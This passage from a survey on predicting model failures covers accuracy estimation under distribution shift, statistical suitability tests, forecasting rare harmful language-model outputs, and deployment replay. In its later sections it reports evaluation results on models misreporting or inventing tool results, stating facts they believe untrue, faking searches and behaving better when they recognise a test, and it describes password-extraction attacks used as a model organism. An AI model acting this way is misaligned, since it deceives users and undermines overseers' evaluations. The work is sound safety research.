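The score ranks the hospitals correctly for each model, but it ranks the models incorrectly at each hospital because model B is more overconfident. This difference helps explain why earlier papers reported much better results. *MANO* (2024) tests one network design at a time across distorted versions of CIFAR-10, and its score, MaNo, reaches an average rank correlation of 0.995. When Yu and colleagues compared different designs, MaNo's correlation was 0.836 on CIFAR-10-C and 0.453 on ImageNet-C.

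Peng, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-based Automated Model Evaluation*, estimated the accuracy of three networks on four natural variants of CIFAR-10 and reported the errors in percentage points. On average, ATC was off by 8.2 points, agreement by 5.9, the nuclear norm by 3.4 and their own energy method by 1.8. On a language task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the errors were, in the same order, 15.8, 12.4, 8.4 and 5.8 points. The energy method had the smallest errors in this comparison but the worst record in ODP-Bench. This is partly because Peng and colleagues fitted a line for each network to convert its score into an accuracy, so they never had to compare the scores of different networks.

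Many papers report R², which ignores whether the fitted line rises or falls. On the paintings in PACS, the energy score had an R² of 0.881 and a rank correlation of −0.911. An evaluator who saw only the R² and chose the model with the highest score would probably get one of the worst. Outliers can also inflate R². On one part of OfficeHome, a collection of pictures of everyday objects, MaNo had an R² of 0.912 but a rank correlation of only 0.475, because a few very inaccurate models dominated the fit.

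A weakness of rank correlation is that it gives the order of bad models as much weight as the order of good ones. In one NICO++ test, ATC's correlation was 0.952 across all the models but only 0.455 among the ten it ranked highest. A hospital that has already narrowed its choice to good models would get less help from ATC than the overall figure suggests. MaNo showed the opposite pattern on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that an earlier model had misclassified. Its overall correlation was only 0.417 (0.209 in the main results), but about 82% of the models it placed in the top tenth belonged there.

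### The energy method's negative scores

The energy method has a negative rank correlation on 23 of the 29 datasets. A method with no useful information would have correlations near zero, with about as many positive as negative. This consistency suggests that the method works but its scores have the wrong sign.

An input's energy is low when the network's raw outputs are large. Peng and colleagues observed that average energy rises as accuracy falls, and they argue that their final score, meta-distribution energy (MDE), tracks the network's loss. A high MDE should then mean low accuracy, but ODP-Bench treats it as a forecast of high accuracy. The algorithm printed in their paper also mislabels the share of wrong answers as accuracy. Neither problem affects their own estimates, which come from a fitted line that can slope either way.

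The numbers in ODP-Bench also fit this explanation. With the sign reversed, the energy method closely matches the dispersion score on several datasets: 0.524 against 0.533 on CIFAR-10.1, 0.565 against 0.563 on DomainNet, and 0.674 against 0.678 on the satellite images of FMoW.

The formula for MDE leaves some doubt. For inputs with energies Z₁, Z₂ and so on, it simplifies to

MDE = ln(Σ exp(Zᵢ)) − average of the Zᵢ.

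If every energy rises by the same amount, both terms rise equally and the score does not change. If only the low energies fall further, the score rises. The definition alone therefore doesn't show whether a higher score means higher or lower accuracy. Results from other papers don't settle this either. *MANO* reports a positive average correlation of 0.920 for the method on distorted CIFAR-10, but some papers in this field, such as *Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift* (2024), report only the absolute values of correlations.

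A reversed sign is the most likely explanation. Correcting it would change the energy method's average correlation from −0.34 to 0.34 and make it effective on five datasets, including CIFAR-10-C, where all ten methods would then work. It would be an ordinary estimator, effective about as often as DoC. Anyone who uses such a score should first check on labelled data whether high values go with high or low accuracy.

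### A test that assumes the model is worse

An estimate does not by itself tell the hospital what to do. If the network is 90% accurate on source data and the estimate for the second hospital is 88.5%, the drop may be acceptable, but it may also be larger than it appears. Pouget and colleagues turn the estimate into a decision with a method they call a suitability filter. The user first chooses a margin m, the largest acceptable drop in accuracy. The filter then works in four steps:

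1. For each input, calculate 12 signals from the model's outputs, such as its confidence, its energy and the gap between its top two answers.
2. On labelled source data that played no part in training or testing, fit a logistic regression that predicts from these signals how likely the model is to be right. This is the correctness estimator.
3. Apply the estimator to the source test set and to the unlabelled deployment data, and average the results for each.
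4. Test whether the deployment average is lower than the source average by more than m.

The last step is a non-inferiority test, which medical researchers use to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an old one. The test starts from the hypothesis that the model is worse by more than m. If the data are strong enough to reject that hypothesis, the filter returns "suitable". Otherwise it returns "inconclusive", which can mean either that the model is worse or that the sample is too small to tell. An ordinary test starts from the hypothesis that there is no difference, so a small sample usually gives the reassuring result that no difference is apparent.

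The test divides the gap by its standard error:

t = (deployment average + m − source average) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂),

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the estimates in the source test set and the deployment data, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of inputs. At the usual 5% significance level, t has to exceed about 1.65. Suppose the source average is 90% over 2,000 images with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the second hospital's average is 88.5% with a standard deviation of 17 points:

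| Images from the hospital | Margin | Gap after adding the margin | Standard error | t | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 points | 1.5 | 0.63 | 2.4 | Suitable |
| 100 | 3 points | 1.5 | 1.73 | 0.9 | Inconclusive |
| 1,000 | 1 point | −0.5 | 0.63 | −0.8 | Inconclusive |

The margin should depend on the lowest accuracy the hospital can accept. If the network is 90% accurate on source data and the hospital needs at least 85%, the margin is 5 points. A fixed margin chosen without considering this can be misleading, because "suitable" means only that the model is not much less accurate than it was on source data. With a 3-point margin, a network that is 60% accurate on source data could pass while misreading more than 40% of the hospital's images.

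### Results on satellite images

Pouget and colleagues tested the filter on satellite images from FMoW, cell images from RxRx1, and comments from CivilComments. Their largest set of results combines nearly 29,000 runs on FMoW, all with a margin of zero. The filter never returned "suitable" in the about 8,400 runs where the model was at least 3 percentage points less accurate on the deployment data than on the source test set. When the drop was smaller, it occasionally returned "suitable" by mistake. When the model was more than 3 points more accurate on the deployment data, the filter returned "suitable" in over 80% of runs, and in 100% when the gain was above 6 points.

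With a margin of zero, the filter is very cautious. The deployment data must look significantly better than the source data to pass, so if the two averages are truly equal, the filter returns "suitable" only about 5% of the time. The perfect record for drops of 3 points or more therefore doesn't carry over to a filter with a 3-point margin, because a 3-point drop is at that filter's boundary.

The runs also provide less evidence than the same number of independent tests would. They combine 46 groups of images, three trained copies of the model, and 210 ways of choosing the labelled source data (46 × 3 × 210 = 28,980). Many of the groups overlap, such as all images from 2013 and European images from 2013. Comparing the filter with always answering "inconclusive" gives a better idea of its usefulness. On FMoW images from later years, the filter made the right decision in 91.9% of runs, while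 always answering "inconclusive" would have been right in nearly 75%. The filter wrongly returned "suitable" in 1.8% of the runs where the model was worse.

Combining 12 signals added little. Energy alone also gave 91.9% correct decisions on the later images, with a false-approval rate of 0.8%. A badly chosen signal, however, can do much worse. The standard deviation of the network's raw outputs had a false-approval rate of 17% on familiar images and 81% on later ones. An evaluator who had tested that signal only on source data would have thought it mediocre, without learning how much worse it would become after a shift.

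### The condition for rare false approvals

The 5% significance level covers only the chance involved in which images the hospital happened to send. It doesn't cover mistakes in the correctness estimator. If the estimator is 10 points too high at the second hospital, a larger sample only makes the filter more certain of the wrong answer. Pouget and colleagues prove that the rate of false approvals stays at or below 5% if the estimator's average error on each dataset is small and known, and the test uses an adjusted margin:

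adjusted margin = m + source error − deployment error.

Each error is the average estimated correctness minus the true accuracy. The paper's definition has the opposite sign from the proof that relies on it, so a programmer should use the version given here. The proof also assumes independent samples and normally distributed estimates. If the estimator overestimates accuracy by the same amount on both datasets, the two errors cancel and the original margin is correct, as with DoC. If the errors are unknown, no guarantee is possible.

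Pouget and colleagues suggest that the model's owner measure the errors by periodically collecting a small labelled sample from a user. Suppose a sample shows that the estimates are 4 points too high at the second hospital and 1 point too high on the source test set. The adjusted margin is 3 + 1 − 4 = 0, and t falls from 2.4 to −2.4, so the result changes from "suitable" to "inconclusive". This change is right because the corrected accuracies are 89% on the source test set and 84.5% at the hospital, and the drop of 4.5 points exceeds the original 3-point margin.

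The accuracy of the correction is limited by the labelled sample. With 100 labelled images, the measured error of 4 points would be uncertain by about 5 points in either direction, which is more than the margin. The hospital could label more images, but it could then use those labels to measure the accuracy directly. In this example, adding the filter's estimates would reduce the number of labels needed for a given precision by only a little over a quarter, even if the estimates were otherwise well calibrated.

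Pouget and colleagues did not adjust the margin in their experiments, because labels from users may be unavailable or unrepresentative. On the later FMoW images, the estimator often overestimated accuracy, and the overestimate grew as accuracy fell. But accuracy fell faster than the overestimate grew, so most wrong decisions were near the boundary between suitable and unsuitable. This may not hold for data other than satellite images. For example, if the network confidently misread images with a scanner's mark, the filter could return "suitable" after a large drop in accuracy. Pouget and colleagues also caution that they designed the filter for covariate shift and average accuracy, not for changes in class shares or for uses in which every error is critical.

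A hospital that gets an inconclusive result can send more images and repeat the test, but each test is another chance of a false approval. The hospital should decide in advance how many tests it will run and use a stricter significance level for each. The simplest correction that Pouget and colleagues describe divides the 5% equally among the planned tests.

### How many labels a check needs

For a random sample of n labelled images and a true accuracy of p, the 95% interval extends about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) on each side. Solving for n gives the number of labels for an interval of plus or minus 5 points:

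n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / 0.05².

| Expected accuracy | Labels for ±5 points | Labels for ±3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 139 | 385 |
| 80% | 246 | 683 |
| 60% | 369 | 1,025 |
| 50% | 385 | 1,068 |

If the evaluator has no idea what accuracy to expect, 385 labels are always enough for a margin of 5 points. If she needs to show that accuracy is above a limit, she needs more labels than a 5-point margin requires. Suppose the true accuracy is 90% and the hospital requires 85%. With 139 labels, the lower end of the interval will be above 85% only about half the time, because about half of all samples will give a result below 90%. She needs about 280 labels for an 80% chance of passing a one-sided test at the 5% level.

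These numbers apply to each group separately. If 7% of the hospital's images come from the emergency department, a random sample of 385 contains about 27 of them. If the model is 60% accurate on those images, the interval would be about 18 points on each side. The hospital should instead label about 369 emergency images and weight each group by its real share when calculating overall accuracy.

Measuring sensitivity requires confirmed cases of the disease. If the network catches about 90% of pneumonia cases, the evaluator needs 139 confirmed cases to measure this to within 5 percentage points. Finding that many would take about 400 random images at Mount Sinai, where the pneumonia rate is 34.2%, but about 11,600 at NIH, where it is 1.2%. Collecting known cases from medical records is quicker but gives a skewed sample of patients.

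### A checklist before launch

1. Write down the lowest acceptable accuracy and sensitivity, overall and for each important group, before seeing any results. Otherwise it is tempting to choose a margin that the network already meets.
2. Test the estimator on a past shift for which the answer is known. The developers of the Mount Sinai network could treat NIH as the new hospital, hide its labels, estimate the accuracy and then compare. The past shift should have the same likely cause as the new one. If the estimate for NIH was 6 points too high, an estimate of 90% for the second hospital may mean 84%, which is too low if the hospital needs 85%.
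3. Label a random sample from the new hospital, following its own diagnostic standard. Use it to check the final estimate, and use other data to choose among estimators. An estimator that someone picked because it matched the sample will look more accurate than it is.
4. Estimate accuracy for each group, and rely on labels wherever the network may be using a shortcut. With ten independent groups that should all fail, a 5% chance of error per test gives a 40% chance that at least one passes. Testing each group at the 0.5% level keeps this chance below 5%.
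5. If the labels and the estimate disagree, follow the labels. If there are too few labels to decide, collect more or limit the network to the groups that have passed. The hospital could use it for ward patients, for example, while radiologists continue to read the emergency images.

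## Forecasting failures too rare to appear in testing

A few hundred labeled X-rays are enough to show whether a network reads 85% or 90% of a hospital's X-rays correctly, but too few to reveal a failure that happens once in a hundred million uses. Such failures matter for language models, which may answer billions of prompts and could do serious harm with a single response, for example by giving someone working instructions for a weapon.

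### Scale without shift

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) give the example of a chat model that is likely to comply with a harmful request for one prompt in a hundred million. A test set of a million random prompts has a 99% chance of containing no such prompt, while ten billion uses would include about a hundred. If the model passes all million tests, that shows with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about three in a million, which would still allow about 30,000 failures in ten billion uses.

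In this example, the test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, so every importance weight is 1. The only difference is that deployment has many more prompts.

Scale and shift have the same effect when the test set lacks a rare kind of prompt that occurs in deployment. Like the car maker with no photographs of fog, the evaluator then has no results for those prompts to reweight. A larger sample would eventually include them, but that might take hundreds of millions of prompts. Shift can also make the rare prompts more common. If a trick for getting around a model's refusals spreads online, prompts that use it may go from one in a hundred million to one in a million.

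A failure rate of one in a hundred million can arise in two ways. Language models choose their words partly at random, so every prompt might have a tiny chance of producing a bad response. Or one prompt in a hundred million might produce a bad response every time. An evaluator can measure the first kind of risk on ordinary prompts but may find no sign of the second there.

### Extrapolating from the highest scores

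Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the fact that the chance of failure varies from prompt to prompt. They measure it on a small test set and forecast how high it will be for the riskiest prompt in a much larger deployment:

1. For each test prompt, find p, the chance that the model's response shows the unwanted behaviour. If the behaviour is a specific sentence, the evaluator can calculate p from the probabilities the model gives to each successive word. Otherwise she generates many responses and counts.
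2. Convert p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. The score is −2.63 for a chance of one in a million, −1.53 for 1% and 0.37 for 50%.
3. Estimate the survival function S(ψ), the share of prompts that score above ψ. With 1,000 test prompts, S is about 1/1,000 at the highest score, 2/1,000 at the second highest, and so on.
4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, to the ten highest scores.
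5. To forecast the riskiest of n prompts, set S to 1/n, solve for ψ, and convert back with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

Suppose the fitted line is log S = −4ψ − 14.908. For the riskiest of 1,000 prompts, log S is −6.908, so ψ is −2 and p is exp(−e²), or about 0.06%. Extending the line gives forecasts for larger deployments:

| Prompts | log S | Highest score | Chance of failure for the riskiest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
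| 1,000 | −6.908 | −2.00 | 0.06% |
| 10,000 | −9.210 | −1.42 | 1.6% |
| 100,000 | −11.513 | −0.85 | 9.7% |
| 1,000,000 | −13.816 | −0.27 | 27% |

An ordinary test, with one response to each of the 1,000 prompts, would have less than a 1% chance of showing any failure. But adding up the chances of failure along the line gives about eight expected failures in a million prompts with one response each. The line also implies that about one prompt in 13 million causes a failure more than half the time. Jones and colleagues forecast the risk of the worst prompt, the share of prompts above a chosen risk, and the chance of at least one failure during deployment.

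The forecast is sensitive to the slope. If the line still gives 0.06% for 1,000 prompts, the forecast for a million is 48% with a slope of −3 and 16% with a slope of −5. Errors this large are not unusual in a slope fitted to only ten points.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many random values approximately follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores lead to the Gumbel type, for which log S is nearly a straight line at the highest scores. They support this assumption with an analogy to how a language model's error falls during training, which is suggestive but not a proof.

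### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each substance and measured how likely four of Anthropic's models were to respond with a particular harmful sentence. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the results for 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. In a second experiment, they gave a model 100,000 different sets of background instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions, such as whether it would resist being shut down.

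They compared the line with a simpler baseline that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of using only the highest. The table gives the average errors in orders of magnitude, where 1 means a factor of ten:

| Forecast | Line through the highest scores | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful sentence: riskiest prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Harmful sentence: share of prompts above a chosen risk* | 0.8 | 3.7 |
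| Harmful sentence: at least one failure | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Harmful choice: riskiest instructions | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Harmful choice: share of instructions above 50% | 1.0 | 4.1 |

*This row uses the chance of a key word within the sentence.

The line was better than the bell curve throughout the table, but its average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The forecasts for the riskiest prompt were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Underestimates give false reassurance, and the line underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

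A model can give the same harmful information in many different words, so testing for one particular sentence can miss it. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test in which they sampled whole responses and looked for a key word anywhere in them. The forecasts for the riskiest prompt were off by 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the highest risk in deployment would equal the highest in the test set. When the highest risk rose from below 50% in testing to above 50% in deployment, the forecast predicted the crossing 75% of the time.

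These deployments were much smaller than real ones. The largest had 500,000 prompts, and none was more than about a thousand times the size of its test set. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of prompts, but they tested neither that scale nor any shift between the test prompts and the deployment prompts. People trying to misuse a model adapt their prompts to its weaknesses, so the riskiest real prompts may not follow a line fitted to earlier ones.

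### Noise, curvature and missing kinds of input

Schwarzer and Niekum split the error of this forecast into three main parts:

| Source of error | Cause | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The test set is a random sample, so its highest scores vary | Usually too high with ten scores |
| Curvature | The true relation between ψ and log S is not straight | Either |
| Missing kinds of input | A rare, risky kind of prompt occurs in deployment but not in the test set | Too low |

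The noise follows the same distribution for every model, apart from its scale. It tends to make the forecast too high because the usual estimate of S treats the top score as less rare than it typically is. This fits the finding that Jones and colleagues' line overestimated more often than it underestimated. Changing the estimate of S can remove the average error, but not the random variation.

Depending on the model, the highest scores may curve away from the fitted line as prompts get rarer. The forecast is too high if the scores rise more slowly than the line, and too low if they rise faster. Bell curves and several other common distributions produce this kind of curvature, so scores that fit a line well in testing may still depart from it for rarer prompts.

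Forecasts can be most wrong when the test set lacks a kind of input that occurs in deployment. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 contains a strange string of characters that makes the model fail 90% of the time. A test set of 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of containing none of these, so the fitted line would usually be unchanged and the forecast for a million prompts would still be 27%. But a million prompts would include about ten with the string, each with a 90% chance of failure. Fitting a better curve to the same 1,000 scores would not help if those scores contain no information about the string.

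Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. They measured the chance that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose for its large error, the forecast from 250 prompts was about 0.05%, but the riskiest of 2,050 further prompts had a 3.2% chance of producing such a response. The forecast can therefore be far too low even when the deployment set is only eight times as large as the test set.

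### Training a model to fail predictably

Two of the three errors depend on the model, so Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts at random into a small test set and a large deployment set, forecast the highest deployment scores from the test set, and adjust the model to reduce the squared error of the forecast.

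A model can also become more predictable because it has become more likely to fail. In one run, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method therefore blocks any adjustment that would raise an individual score.

They tested this in two artificial settings. In the password game, a small language model is told never to reveal a password, and each prompt is an attempt to extract it. About 0.3% of the prompts end in text that a program has optimised to extract the password, so a test set of 44 usually contains none of them and a deployment set of 891 usually contains some. In the gridworld, an agent has to reach a goal on an 8 × 8 grid. About 0.15% of the layouts contain many traps and the rest have none. The agent's risk score is its regret, which is how much less reward it gets than the best possible route would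 give.

| Result on new passwords or layouts | Training for predictability | Ordinary training against failure |
|---|---|---|
| Password game: squared forecast error divided by | 60 | Less than 6 |
| Password game: highest chance of a leak | About 40 orders of magnitude lower | About 40 orders of magnitude lower |
| Gridworld: squared forecast error divided by | 14 | 15 |
| Gridworld: highest regret | Cut to 29% | Cut to 38% |

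A 60-fold reduction in squared error is about an 8-fold reduction in the error itself. In the gridworld, ordinary training improved the forecast as much as training for predictability did. Training for predictability did better there only when Schwarzer and Niekum also applied a fixed correction, based on past errors, to each forecast. It then improved the forecast by a factor of 52, compared with 26 for ordinary training.

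Part of the improvement comes from reducing the risk itself. When training pushes all the highest scores down and closer together, there is less variation for the forecast to miss. Schwarzer and Niekum examined this in a harder version of the password game, where their main method cut the squared error by a factor of 185. After they rescaled the scores to undo the compression, the squared error was about five times its value before training. They consider the gain from compression valid, since a forecaster benefits from it too, but it doesn't show that the method straightened the line.

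They also developed a version that changes the model as little as possible and limits this compression, after their first attempts on WildChat left the models unable to reply normally. The new version reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in the harder password game and 3.2 on the toxic WildChat prompts, and most of the gain remained after the rescaling. The forecast improved for 33 of the 40 new sets of WildChat prompts. The highest chance of an offensive opening typically fell by a factor of about 50, though at least one prompt in every set became riskier.

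#### How far the artificial settings carry

The password game is a model organism, a system set up to show a particular failure so that researchers can study it. The game and the gridworld are good evidence that a missing kind of input can ruin a forecast, and that training can reduce the problem when developers have examples of that kind. The training data in both settings included such examples, with optimised attacks in the password game and traps in the gridworld. Developers of a real chat model would not know every dangerous kind of prompt, and the experiments don't show that training on known kinds makes unknown ones predictable.

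The improvements are unlikely to be the same size in real use. The deployment sets were only about 20 times as large as the test sets, the largest trained model had 8 billion parameters, and a leak counted only if the reply began with the password. A model could learn to leak it later instead. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in 8,064 longer replies from each of several models. The original model leaked the password in 388 and the trained model in none, so the training had not just delayed the leaks. The WildChat experiment is closer to real use, but an offensive first word is a much simpler failure than helping someone build a weapon.

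### Importance sampling

An evaluator who knows which prompts are dangerous can test more of them and correct for the excess. This method, called importance sampling, weights results the same way as the estimate for the car's pedestrian classifier. Suppose half of her 1,000 test prompts are of a kind that makes up one in a hundred million prompts in deployment. Each of these 500 prompts gets a weight of 0.00000001 / 0.5, or two in a hundred million. If the model fails on 400 of them and on none of the others, its estimated failure rate is 400 × 0.00000002 / 1,000, or eight in a billion. In ten billion uses, that would mean about 80 failures.

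She would need about 50 billion random prompts to observe 400 such failures at their natural rate. But the estimate depends on knowing how common the dangerous prompts are. If they are one in ten million, there would be 800 failures instead of 80. Importance sampling also misses dangerous kinds of prompt that she never thought to include. Similarly, searching labelled test data for the worst group can only find groups that are already in the data.

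Wu and Hilton studied importance sampling in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. According to Jones and colleagues, Wu and Hilton estimated how often a model would produce one specific token (a word or part of a word) on artificially generated prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum add that Wu and Hilton compared importance sampling with a form of extrapolation based on the model's raw outputs. Wu and Hilton estimated how often a failure occurs over all prompts, whereas Schwarzer and Niekum forecast the risk of the single worst prompt.

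Schwarzer and Niekum prefer extrapolation for severe failures because importance sampling deliberately causes many of them, which may be dangerous even in a test. This objection is strongest for a model that can act on real systems. For a model that only writes text in a closed test, the larger risk is usually trusting an extrapolation that misses a whole kind of prompt. An evaluator can use both methods, with importance sampling for dangers they can identify in advance and extrapolation for gradual increases in risk among ordinary prompts.

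### Replaying real use before release

Both methods work best with prompts like those that users will actually send. A developer that already has a model in use can take them from past conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this:

1. Sample recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying information, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
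2. Let the new model write the next response.
3. Search the responses for new kinds of misbehaviour, and use another model to count the known kinds.
4. After release, count the same behaviours in real conversations and compare the rates.

They forecast 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4 by replaying conversations with GPT-5.2. The table shows six of them, as rates per 100,000 responses:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
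|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Stating facts it has indicated are untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first two forecasts were very accurate, but the last was 21 times too low and in the wrong direction. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 over several releases.

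Williams and colleagues also compared replay with OpenAI's existing test, which uses prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. Replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%) and the existing test in 7 (54%). Replay's lead narrows when smaller changes are included, with 20 of 27 predictions correct compared with 16 for the existing test.

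A simpler forecast is that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, replay beat this forecast on 11 of the 20 behaviours but was no better overall. Among the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay did better on 8, but a developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change that much. The team also made the replay forecasts after the release, because it had improved its software, but finalised them before looking at the real results.

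To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Its rates should have matched those in real use, but some differed widely, so the largest errors came mainly from differences between the replay software and the real service. Without those differences, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because developers can fix software more easily than they can predict how users will change.

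Replay also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test and behave better than usual. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with nearly 100% of conventional tests.

Replay is harder when a model can edit files or send messages, because a new model could do real damage during the test. Williams and colleagues used a second language model to imitate tool responses in about 120,000 coding sessions. When this second model had access to the original session, the code and records of earlier tool responses, a third model could no longer tell its imitations from real responses. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a similar approach for customer-service agents, in which artificial responses replace any tool that could change real records. The approach found faulty tool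 calls before release but did not test the real systems behind the tools. Its batches of 100 conversations are also suited to common faults, since a failure that affects 1% of conversations has a 37% chance of being absent from a batch.

Outside evaluators rarely have access to private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent OpenAI conversations. The replay was accurate enough to identify which failures are common, but WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024 and contains few of the tasks people now give to models with tools.

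Replay alone can still miss rare failures. OpenAI states that its experiments could not measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, and a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a replay of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations that are likely to cause failures and correcting for the excess, as in importance sampling. An evaluator could also measure the probability of failure for each replayed prompt, fit a line through the highest probabilities and extend it, as Jones and colleagues do. But if the new model can do things the old one couldn't, users will send new kinds of prompt that the old conversations may not contain.

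## Prediction before deployment compared with detection at run time

No test before launch can cover every input that arrives later, so the second hospital may also want a run-time detector that sends suspicious X-rays to a radiologist as they come in. The detector is meant to pick out the individual images that the model gets wrong, which a forecast of how many mistakes to expect does not do.

### How a detector scores an input

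Many detectors use the network's raw outputs, one number for each label. The simplest score is confidence, which researchers in this field call the maximum softmax probability. Another is the energy score:

energy = −ln(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …),

where z₁, z₂ and so on are the raw outputs. Low confidence or high energy counts as suspicious. The two scores can disagree about the same image:

| Raw outputs (healthy, pneumonia) | Confidence | Energy |
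|---|---|---|
| 4, 1 | 0.95 | −4.05 |
| 1, −2 | 0.95 | −1.05 |
| 4, 4 | 0.50 | −4.69 |

Confidence depends on the gap between the network's two outputs, while energy depends on their overall level and is higher when they are low. The first two images have the same confidence, but the second has much higher energy because both of its outputs are low. The third image has the lowest energy of the three, even though neither label scores clearly higher than the other.

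Other detectors use the network's features, the numbers it computes just before the raw outputs. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features f lie from the average features μ of the nearest class:

D² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training features. This measures distance in units of the training spread. A deviation of 0.5 counts as five units if the feature's spread is 0.1, but as only half a unit if the spread is 1. The distance can also reveal unusual combinations of features.

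Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, showed that a model's confidence can help detect unfamiliar inputs even when it is misleading as a probability. Their digit classifier had an average confidence of 0.91 on random noise, but its confidence was higher for a real digit than for a noise image about 90% of the time. Confidence was less useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs that were close to the training data. When a program trained to label parts of speech in newspaper text was given words from blogs, its confidence was higher for a newspaper word than for a blog word only 61% of the time.

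### One threshold, two kinds of mistake

To turn a score into a decision, the hospital needs a threshold. Suppose 950 of its 1,000 daily X-rays are of a familiar kind and 50 come from an unfamiliar scanner. The suspicion scores follow a bell curve centred on 0 for familiar images and on 2 for unfamiliar ones, each with a spread of 1:

| Threshold | False alarms (of 950) | Unfamiliar images caught (of 50) | Missed | Share of flagged images that are unfamiliar |
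|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 151 | 42 | 8 | 22% |
| 1.64 | 48 | 32 | 18 | 40% |
| 2.32 | 10 | 19 | 31 | 66% |

Raising the threshold from 1.00 to 2.32 avoids 141 unnecessary reviews but lets 23 more unfamiliar images through. The right threshold depends on how much a review costs and how much harm a missed image can do.

Researchers usually grade detectors by AUROC, the chance that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher suspicion score than a random familiar one. It is the same measure as the AUC in the pneumonia study, applied to suspicion scores. Here it is 0.92 in every row because it doesn't depend on the threshold. It also doesn't depend on how common unfamiliar images are. If only one image in 1,000 were unfamiliar, the AUROC would still be 0.92, but the middle threshold would produce nearly 80 false alarms for every unfamiliar image it caught.

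Hendrycks and Gimpel warn about this and also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average share of flagged cases that are real mistakes. They used a digit classifier's confidence to find its mistakes. The classifier was wrong on 1.7% of test images, and the AUROC was 0.97, but the precision-recall area was only 0.48.

### Are all existing methods "post-hoc"?

Bansal and colleagues present CREDS as a break with earlier work. They write that "all existing OOD detection methods are post-hoc" and rely on metrics such as accuracy and AUROC during inference. The "post-hoc" claim is true in the sense that detectors, by definition, score live inputs. But researchers also use "post-hoc" for scores that anyone can compute from a finished model without retraining it, and in that sense the claim is false, because some detection methods change the training itself.

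A detector can run without the information needed to evaluate it. An evaluator needs the correct labels to compute accuracy, and she needs to know which inputs are unfamiliar to compute AUROC. She usually has neither at run time, but confidence, energy and the Mahalanobis distance don't require this information about the inputs being scored. She can set a threshold using only familiar images, for example so that 95% of them pass, and measure AUROC on test collections before deployment.

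Methods for predicting failure before deployment also existed before 2026. Guillory and co-authors estimated accuracy from unlabelled data in 2021, and Garg and co-authors did so in 2022. That same year, Thams and co-authors predicted the effect of hypothetical shifts from source data alone. The new part of CREDS is its formula.

### The argument that detectors measure the wrong thing

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, make a more serious objection to detectors that rely on a trained classifier. Their argument has four premises:

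1. A classifier learns features that separate its training classes from one another. It has no reason to learn what separates those classes from everything else.
2. A score based on features measures whether an input's features are unusual.
3. A score based on outputs measures whether the classifier is unsure which of its labels to choose.
4. An input from another distribution can have ordinary features and a confident label, while a familiar input can have unusual features or an uncertain label.

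They conclude that such detectors will always make some mistakes, however cleverly researchers design the score.

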